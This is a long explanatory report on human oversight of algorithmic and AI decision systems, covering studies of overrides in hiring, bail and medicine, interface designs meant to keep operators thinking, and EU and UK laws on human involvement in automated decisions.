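The best evidence from workplaces predates current AI and concerns much simpler tools. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that recruited for similar low-skilled service jobs, in which the median worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25 per cent longer.

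The researchers then looked at 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and passed over a higher-rated one. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who left about 6 per cent sooner.

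Some of the greens whom managers passed over were hired in a later month, which makes it possible to check whether managers had good reasons for their exceptions, such as an unusually weak group of greens. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired before them was only 4 per cent and could be chance. At the firms that measured output, exceptions did not seem to bring in more productive workers either.

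The data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for local labour markets and found similar results where green applicants were plentiful, so declined offers are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The study also compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so it doesn't show whether allowing none would be best. The researchers mention a cap on exceptions as an alternative to a ban.

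Bail decisions are harder to evaluate, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem using 37,855 cases from a large American city that assigned them almost at random to 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. A points-based algorithm recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

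For each judge, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those it considered safest. This was possible because some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and random assignment meant that their defendants resembled those whom stricter judges had jailed. Because the release rate was kept fixed, judges didn't count as less accurate just for being more willing to release people.

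The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. Many reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became more likely to jail other defendants with low scores.

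The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they probably made better use of information outside the score. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

Letting only these judges override would be difficult, because the researchers could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify them. The results for any one judge were too imprecise, and a court with less data would find it even harder to identify the good ones. The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically took less than five minutes, so the study provides little evidence of how well they could decide with more time and a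 chance to question the defendant.

Simply pressing judges to comply may not help either, as the earlier evidence on judges facing re-election suggests.

### Is a person with an AI better than the AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems are now well out of date. The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), with 420 papers. The table shows the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

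| Human and AI together, compared with | Experiments from 2020–2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI's help, but the combination usually does worse than the stronger of the two alone. In the older experiments, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

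In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. People's overrides therefore spoiled about four more answers than they corrected per 100 reviews, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

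The results behind these averages vary a lot. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the older analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In the new analysis, only 171 of 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers. The comparison is also demanding because it picks the better performer, person or AI, after the results are in, whereas an employer has to know in advance which will do better.

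In two medical studies with strong models, AI helped doctors, but doctors using it didn't clearly outperform AI alone. For *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another randomised trial, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but didn't clearly beat the AI. That conclusion held whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctors.

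### What operators know

Operators sometimes know things that the data leave out, which is the usual argument for leaving them discretion. The nurse Adam Hart could see a dialysis catheter that made the standard treatment dangerous. The best bail judges also seem to have had useful information, and the physicians in the GPT-5.4 study included appropriate steps that the AI had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added the good AI suggestions they left out, their plans would have beaten both their actual plans and the AI's. The physicians had something to contribute, and the loss came from how they used the AI.

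The value of a second opinion depends on whether people and the AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone because their errors tended to cancel out. But *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which covers ten datasets, found that when the AI was wrong, people judging independently tended to make the same choice. Whether an operator adds information therefore depends on the task, and an employer can test it by checking how the operator's overrides turned out.

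### Rare and severe failures

A system can be right 99 per cent of the time and still occasionally make a catastrophic error, which testing may not reveal. If a system makes such an error once in 1,000 cases on average, a trial of 1,000 cases has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Testers need about 3,000 cases without a catastrophic error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

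The choice of system also matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues found that AI recommendations could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model, mostly because they left out something the patient needed. A hospital would be making a serious mistake if it automated decisions with the worst of these models because its average score looked good.

But an operator protects patients from such failures only if she notices them, and she may also decide badly in the cases where the system fails. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested physicians on complex cases because the researchers' model gave good advice overall but poor advice in those cases. The physicians often chose poorly in them too. People also make some very bad decisions of their own. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians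 and Frontier Language Models* (2026), 20.7 per cent of physicians' answers to 150 primary care cases were rated poor or very poor, compared with 4.7 per cent for the best AI model.

People may even step in less when they are most needed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations. In the dermatology study, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the AI's sources seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

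The risk of rare disasters is a strong reason to test for severe errors as well as average ones, and to avoid using the systems on cases they handle badly, but it is a weaker reason to have someone approve every case.

### The same mistake at every site

Different doctors probably make different mistakes, but software used in 100 hospitals may give the wrong answer for the same kind of patient in all of them. Liu and colleagues mention that an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model was already in wide use when an outside evaluation found that it missed 67 per cent of sepsis patients, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients.

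Local operators could in theory contain an error in a recommendation tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool used in government detention that stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it, and supervisors reversed more of the releases officers granted. The staff may have thought the change was a new policy they ought to follow. Even so, having two people review each case did little to keep the software change from affecting detainees.

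An operator at one site also can't easily notice a systematic error. A nurse who sees three missed cases can't tell whether they were bad luck without comparing records from, say, 100 hospitals. The supplier of a shared system can, however, correct the error everywhere at once, which nobody can do with 62 judges.

### Who takes over when the system fails?

People who never make decisions may be unable to step in when a system breaks down. The evidence on lost skills is mixed in medicine but clearer in aviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened skills they need when it fails, including awareness of the situation and the ability to diagnose the failure and decide what to do next.

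The need for people who can take over during an outage is a good argument for making them practise, for example by giving them some cases to decide without the system. It doesn't support keeping them as approvers, since clicking "approve" gives them hardly any practice in diagnosing failures. An organisation that relies on its approvers as a reserve may find out during an outage that they can't take over.

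### Removing the approver

Some tasks should probably have no human approver at all. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show what an approver would have to do to earn her place. In their model, a system is right with probability $p_a$. The person checking it detects a share $\phi$ of its errors and then gets those cases right with probability $p_w$. The chance of a right result is

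$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

If a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and an operator detects half its errors and fixes 80 per cent of those, accuracy rises to 94 per cent. If she detects none, it stays at 90 per cent, even if she signs off every decision. This model favours the operator because it leaves out correct answers she might change to wrong ones. It also implies that a tiny difference in how well people can check may move them from checking carefully to not checking at all, since below some level of ability checking is no longer worth the effort.

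An approver who catches no errors still costs money and causes delay. She also makes the process look safer than it is, and she may take the blame when it goes wrong. If an organisation can't give her the time or information to do better, letting the system decide and saying so would be more honest.

Before removing operators' discretion, an organisation would have to test the system alone against the system with operators, using its own cases and weighting errors by their seriousness. This is difficult when a decision prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise, as when a judge jails a defendant who might have behaved well if released. The organisation would also need an agreed goal to test against. Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied had one legal objective, to release most people while limiting misconduct. In sentencing, judges may weigh several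 aims at once, and measuring accuracy can't settle how much each should count.

When a system leaves people less discretion, someone with the power to switch it off has to answer for its results. People should regularly decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer, to detect new errors and stay in practice. Anyone harmed by a decision needs a way to reach a person who can change it. The system also needs limits, so that unfamiliar cases go to someone with the time to decide them properly.

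Organisations can also automate part of a job and leave a whole decision to people. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision themselves. Professional recruiters had expected otherwise, but the AI-led interviews resulted in 12 per cent more job offers, which doesn't necessarily mean better hires.

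The rail controller's employer could apply the same test. If her overrides in those eight seconds make more decisions worse than better, the software could issue routine orders itself and leave her the cases it handles badly, with enough time to think about them. If her overrides help, she probably needs more than eight seconds.

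## Which designs keep operators exercising judgement?

Extra time helps the rail controller only if she uses it to examine the case. Designers often try to encourage this by having the system explain its recommendation, with mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, found that common kinds of explanation reduced over-reliance in easy decisions but not in hard ones. Researchers have therefore tried changing when and how the operator gets the AI's advice.

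### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts people's habits and makes them think before they act. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. With AI, a common version hides the recommendation until the operator has recorded her own answer. The rail controller would choose one of her six actions before seeing that the software recommended "hold". If she had chosen the diversion, she would at least know that she disagreed with the recommendation.

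In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating and cumbersome, so an employer who chose an interface by asking staff which one they liked could easily end up with the one that did least to make them think.

*AI Watchdog* cites a newer study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods all failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly among participants who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking, who are probably also the most likely to accept a recommendation unchecked.

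Operators who record their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation may still abandon it when the two disagree. The physicians in the dermatology experiment answered first, and many still gave up a right answer when the AI's sources seemed to support a wrong one. An operator in a hurry can also enter an arbitrary answer just to see the recommendation.

Committing to an answer can also make people too stubborn. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists were more likely to accept an AI's advice on triage (how urgently patients need care) when it matched their own judgement. Someone who has committed to a wrong answer may reject the advice that would have corrected it. Judging first is therefore most useful where operators know something the system doesn't.

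Forming a view before seeing the recommendation also takes longer. If a caseworker needs three minutes to form her own view and one minute to check a recommendation, 60 cases take three hours instead of one. Her employer could limit the extra work to a random sample of cases, which would still show how often she changes her mind after seeing the recommendation.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

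Telling operators that the system makes mistakes is simpler than changing the interface. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested this with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played human resources professionals. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated everyone's suitability. The researchers built three errors into each set of ratings. Two applicants scored too high although they lacked an essential requirement, and one scored too low because the dashboard hadn't recognised an academic title. Participants could discover the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

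One group got basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. The last group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
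| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Rating of own decisions (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who had read the warning checked more, although only some of the differences were statistically significant. They didn't reliably choose better applicants, but they rated their own decisions higher than people with basic instructions did. A warning may therefore make operators more confident without making them more accurate. But the task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since even people without a warning got more than four of the five choices right on average.

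Kupfer and colleagues recommend such warnings partly because participants who checked more also chose better. But the warning itself didn't improve choices, and conscientious or able people may both check more and choose better.

The reminder of responsibility made people feel more responsible but did not reliably increase how much they checked. This seems to conflict with an older study by Skitka and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. In that study, holding people accountable reduced their errors only if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Kupfer's participants expected to explain their reasoning, which they may have thought they could do without checking.

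The researchers also varied the display. Some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw separate ratings spent longer on the overview page (181 seconds for the first job, compared with 106), but didn't check the underlying information more.

### Evidence about several options

Three ratings still tell the operator whom the system prefers. Zhang tried a larger change with airline pilots, who sometimes have to divert to another airport because a passenger falls ill or the weather turns bad. With colleagues, he built four versions of a tool to help them choose:

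- The basic version displayed information about nearby airports without any AI.
- The recommendation version suggested airports once an emergency had begun.
- The hints version pointed out possible problems at individual airports throughout the flight, such as a storm on the way, but didn't recommend one.
- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

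Thirty-two professional pilots each used one version in three simulated flights. In the last flight, the AI's evaluation made Hanover look best but didn't account for heavy traffic there. Pilots with the recommendation version chose Hanover significantly more often than those with the basic version. Pilots with hints were better at avoiding it, even when they also got a recommendation, but they still chose it more often than pilots without AI.

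Hints therefore reduced, but did not eliminate, the harm from the AI's mistake. With only about eight pilots per version, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The Hanover flight also tested only what happens when the AI is wrong, so it can't show which version would lead to the best decisions over a year of flying.

Pilots who got only a recommendation were no faster than those who got only hints, because they had to review a conclusion they had not helped reach. All the pilots liked the hints, but some felt that recommendations shut them out of the decision. The pilots said the hardest part of a diversion was gathering the information, not choosing an airport, so even the version without AI was popular.

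Other systems could support operators in the same way. CONCERN gives hospital staff a risk rating and leaves them to find out what is wrong. Operators may not need a long list of options either, since the drone supervisors felt about as autonomous with two real options as with six. But giving people less of an answer doesn't always make them more careful. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and less likely still when they saw a complete solution, perhaps because they could check every step.

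### Advice that arrives late

Zhang thinks recommendations should come towards the end of a decision. In the second simulated flight, adding recommendations to the hints made pilots faster. The hints had helped them prepare a plan during normal flight, and the recommendation then confirmed it. Unlike a forcing function, this design didn't require pilots to record an answer, because airline pilots already keep a fallback airport in mind as part of their work.

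Late advice therefore suits jobs where people can prepare. The rail controller can't do much in eight seconds, but if her screen had shown all morning which routes around the junction were open, she might already have had a plan when the train lost power. Even then, a sudden emergency could disrupt her thinking. The pilots tended to return to working from the AI's evaluation when an emergency interrupted their preparation.

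A late recommendation is also weaker confirmation than it seems if it comes from the same system as the earlier hints. A pilot who has planned around the AI's assessment of Hanover learns nothing new about the traffic there when the AI recommends Hanover.

### Questions and objections from the system

A system could also challenge the operator after giving its advice. A *reflection machine* prompts her with questions, such as why the system might have made this recommendation, what it might have overlooked and whether there is another interpretation. A *defeater* gives her a specific reason for doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues take the term from a 2025 framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, which distinguishes two types. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt the system's data or reliability, such as a blurred scan. A *rebutting defeater* is evidence for a different conclusion, such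 as blood results that fit another disease better.

Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias because they show operators contrary evidence that they might otherwise not look for or might give too little weight. They argue for both tools mainly on philosophical grounds and don't test either, but they cite research suggesting that prompts for reflection can strengthen critical thinking.

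Operators might defer to the reflection machine instead. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions and doesn't present its output as fact. This reply is only partly convincing. By their own description, the machine might also highlight inconsistent data or an unusual patient, and a question such as "Have you considered the patient's smoking?" directs attention to one fact and away from others.

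Operators may also learn to answer the questions as mechanically as they once clicked "approve". Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and, to counter it, suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the operator has written. They also say that reflection machines don't suit decisions that people have to make within seconds.

Defeaters could also overload operators with false alarms, as sepsis alerts do. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and defeaters appear for 40 of the wrong ones (80 per cent) and 95 of the 950 right ones (10 per cent). Only 40 of the 135 defeaters, or about 30 per cent, would then be justified.

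### Making oversight worth doing

Prompts and hints do little for an operator who sees no point in the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people with expertise in psychology or computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They wanted clear responsibilities, a better idea of where the AI was likely to fail, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other overseers and the AI.

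The researchers combined these wishes with an existing theory of work design to describe five characteristics of good oversight work. In the three-month study of tutors who oversaw a learning assistant, Faas and colleagues used questionnaires, weekly meetings and two workshops to assess how far the tutors' job had each characteristic.

| Characteristic | What it means | What the tutors experienced at first |
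|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work is varied and has a purpose | They found it repetitive and often boring |
| Mastery | Overseers understand the AI and their role, and learn how they are doing | They didn't know what they were aiming for or whether their feedback had any effect |
| Autonomous | Overseers control how and when they work | They were mostly satisfied |
| Relational | Overseers have contact with colleagues and the people affected | They felt cut off from the students |
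| Tolerable | The workload is manageable and the AI's tasks are clearly separate | They could manage the work but weren't sure it was worth the effort |

Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week. In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations (for example, by length), save them for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. They could also read comments on their feedback in an inbox. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to change the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain less and give away less in its hints.

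The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter made the work less dull by letting them concentrate on conversations that interested them, but it could also leave mistakes in dull conversations unread. One tutor said that sharing created "a sense of community", but in the questionnaires, all but one rated the work as equally or less relational than before. The researchers suspect that the new page made tutors notice how little contact they had. Ratings of mastery improved for all but one tutor, whose rating stayed the same.

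Even so, the tutors doubted that their interventions mattered, because they couldn't tell what happened to the feedback they gave each week. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't solve this problem. Someone has to act on the feedback and let the tutors see the result.

The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One tutor noticed that they had called something a problem in one conversation and judged it the opposite way in another. Software can show tutors where they disagree, but the teaching team has to decide how much help the assistant should give a student.

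The study can't show whether the changes improved oversight. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, there was no comparison group, and the researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found.

### Showing what colleagues decided, and why

The cancer specialists who used RadPlan, the AI system that drafts radiation plans, complained instead that they were accepting its plans without knowing why it had suggested them. Ehsan and colleagues responded with *social transparency*, a display beside the AI's dose prediction that showed who had made which decisions, when and why. A colleague's note might explain, for example, that visa restrictions had limited the treatment options for a patient from abroad, which the AI's data didn't show.

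Staff said the display helped them judge when to trust the AI. Seeing colleagues override the AI also reminded them that their own quick approvals might be a sign of reduced attention. One oncologist reported that in one month the team had caught 23 dose-limit violations that the AI had missed, and the team used its records to argue successfully against a staff cut.

This is promising, but the evidence comes mainly from what staff said, and the researchers didn't compare these staff with a group that used RadPlan without the display. An operator could also start deferring to colleagues instead of the AI. The clinicians thought their habit of challenging one another would prevent this, but it might not in a more hierarchical hospital. To keep the display from becoming surveillance, the researchers let staff hide their names, gave only clinicians access to the records and kept the records separate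 from performance figures.

Some clinicians had also devised their own habits. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another outlined organs by hand in a weekly session. A physicist introduced a voluntary form of judging first, a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it and the closest won a coffee. After three quick approvals in a row, an oncologist would review a case without the AI. The researchers didn't measure whether any of these habits preserved skills, and most staff hadn't adopted them.

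### Rules, workload and practice

Operators with good judgement still need to be able to act on it. Participants in Ehsan and colleagues' study wanted a way to override the AI or switch it off without penalty. One hospital administrator said that anyone held responsible for the AI's failures needed "veto power without retaliation". Another proposal was to block some approvals until a second clinician had written down a reason, so that agreeing would take effort too.

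Ehsan and colleagues tried out these ideas in two workshops, where seven people from radiation oncology and ten from software development applied them to imagined scenarios. The participants thought the ideas could work, but nobody tested whether they improved real decisions. Removing penalties could also encourage bad overrides, like those most of the bail judges made, so operators would need to learn how their overrides turned out.

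Such feedback has been partly tested. The tutors valued comments on their work but wanted them sooner and more often. One physicist in the RadPlan study wanted the AI to learn from overrides too, by becoming less confident wherever staff repeatedly corrected it. That would show operators that their judgement mattered, but the AI would also learn their mistakes unless someone checked whether the overrides were right.

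Simple arithmetic and the evidence that time pressure makes errors worse both support limiting workloads. If a case takes two minutes to read properly, 200 cases take six hours and 40 minutes. An employer who expects a clerk to approve 200 a day alongside other duties has in effect decided that she won't read them all. The employer could reduce the number or ask her to review a sample thoroughly, as the tutors did. Their workload was manageable, but the study didn't compare workloads, so it can't show where a limit should be.

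Staff also need protected time to practise regularly without AI. For someone who spends 30 hours a week on plans, RadPlan's 15 per cent time saving frees four and a half hours, and some staff wanted to use part of this time for manual practice and reviewing one another's work. When a physicist argued for practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster". The workshop participants proposed monthly drills, but these have not yet been put into practice. A hospital could test them by giving drills to some staff and not others, then comparing how well both groups plan without AI several months later.

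Letting operators help choose and change their tools can reveal needs that designers have missed. The display of colleagues' reasons responded to concerns that RadPlan's users had raised, and the tutors had been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels before the researchers built a page for it. Neither study compared these tools with ones that managers had chosen alone. Operators' preferences also can't replace testing a design, since people disliked the forcing functions that reduced over-reliance most.

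## What do laws on human oversight ask of the operator?

Laws on human oversight place almost no duties on the operator. They mostly bind the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it. A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves open. A caseworker at a public benefits agency uses a private company's software, which scores each claim for the risk that the claimant isn't entitled to the money. If the score is above a cut-off, the software suggests refusing the claim. The caseworker can open the file and change the result, but she approves 98 per cent of the suggestions, spending about six seconds on each.

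### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has special rules for *high-risk* systems. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The first group includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, so the caseworker's software would normally count as high-risk.

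According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current legal text, providers (the companies that develop or sell these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
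- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do, so a caseworker who could override every score but never does breaks no rule in it. It also doesn't forbid automation bias. The provider only has to make it possible for her to stay aware of the bias, perhaps with a warning in the manual. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about errors made people check more but didn't reliably improve their choices.

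Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this division of labour because automation bias also depends on the work setting, which the provider doesn't control. Even if the provider trained the caseworker perfectly, her agency could still give her 600 claims a day. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists, but can't easily tell whether the caseworker has it in mind on her four-hundredth claim.

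The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency, as the *deployer*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record when each claim was opened and closed, they will show the six seconds between the two.

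Neither article mentions time. "Necessary support" could well include enough time to read a file, but no court has decided this, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. An inspector would need to know whether the caseworker understands the score, what happens to her when she overrides it and how many claims she has to finish. The six seconds would be less damning if she had read the file before the score appeared.

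The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for the police and border authorities. But the Act doesn't specify what verifying involves.

### When do these duties apply?

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

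| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New stand-alone system, such as one for benefits or hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

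The caseworker's agency may therefore have until 2030 to comply if it already has its software and doesn't change it much. A private lender could keep an old system for longer. A supplier that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change.

Article 14 may not apply directly to some systems. The Act leaves high-risk AI in railway equipment, cars and aircraft to the EU's separate laws on those products, and those laws might cover the rail controller's software. The Commission can also limit the oversight duties for certain other products if existing safety law protects people at least as well.

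A weaker duty to train staff does apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules on AI literacy apply from February 2025 and are enforced from August 2026. But since the July amendment, providers and deployers only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### When the score is the decision

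The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers the caseworker's agency. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

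The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for an organisation to avoid these rules by having an employee approve each result in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked, SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

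The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise, the court reasoned, borrowers couldn't count on getting the score explained. The bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to because it officially had made no decision.

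By the same reasoning, if the agency draws strongly enough on the scores, the company that scores benefit claims may be making decisions about claimants, regardless of what the caseworker clicks. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the EU court took the German court's description of lenders' behaviour as given. The EU court set no percentage above which a score becomes a decision.

The caseworker's 98 per cent agreement with the software wouldn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show how often a bad score leads to a refusal. Suppose the software suggests paying 900 of 1,000 claims and refusing the 100 with bad scores, and she overrides 20 suggestions. If all 20 were suggested refusals, 80 per cent of the bad scores led to a refusal, but if all 20 were suggested payments, every bad score did.

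The kind of evidence the court accepted also has a weakness. The court asked how strongly lenders relied on the score, but its finding was about how often they refused a loan after a bad score. A decision that agrees with a score doesn't prove that the person deferred to it, so a claimant's lawyer would have a stronger case with a sample of claims that caseworkers had decided without seeing the score.

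If the agency calculates the scores itself, the question is whether six seconds of human attention stop a decision from being "solely" automated. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned organisations against fabricating human involvement. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who never opens the file would probably fail this test, but the guidelines don't bind courts.

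An agency that failed this test wouldn't necessarily have to add a more careful human, since a national law could authorise automated benefit decisions with safeguards. In the SCHUFA case, the German court doubted that Germany had such a law for credit scores, because its statute regulated how companies used the scores but not how credit agencies produced them.

Article 22 may change. In late 2025, the Commission proposed a reform that would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited outside limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that governments had apparently dropped this change from an early compromise text. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on the wider reform. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance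 on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies for now.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has already relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions without a human. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, which would matter if the claims the caseworker handles included medical records.

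The Act also defines a decision as "solely automated" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. Ministers can make regulations specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

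In its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said that human reviewers should not routinely apply a system's recommendation. They need real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and should weigh it against all the available data and any additional factors.

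If the caseworker worked in Leeds, her power to change the result would count in the agency's favour, but her six seconds would count against it. Her approval rate alone would matter less. It is less clear whether each decision has to pass the test separately. She might examine 20 files thoroughly and approve the other 980 with little scrutiny. The Act refers to the taking of "the decision", which suggests that her care over the 20 would not help the other 980 pass, but an agency would probably defend its procedure as a whole.

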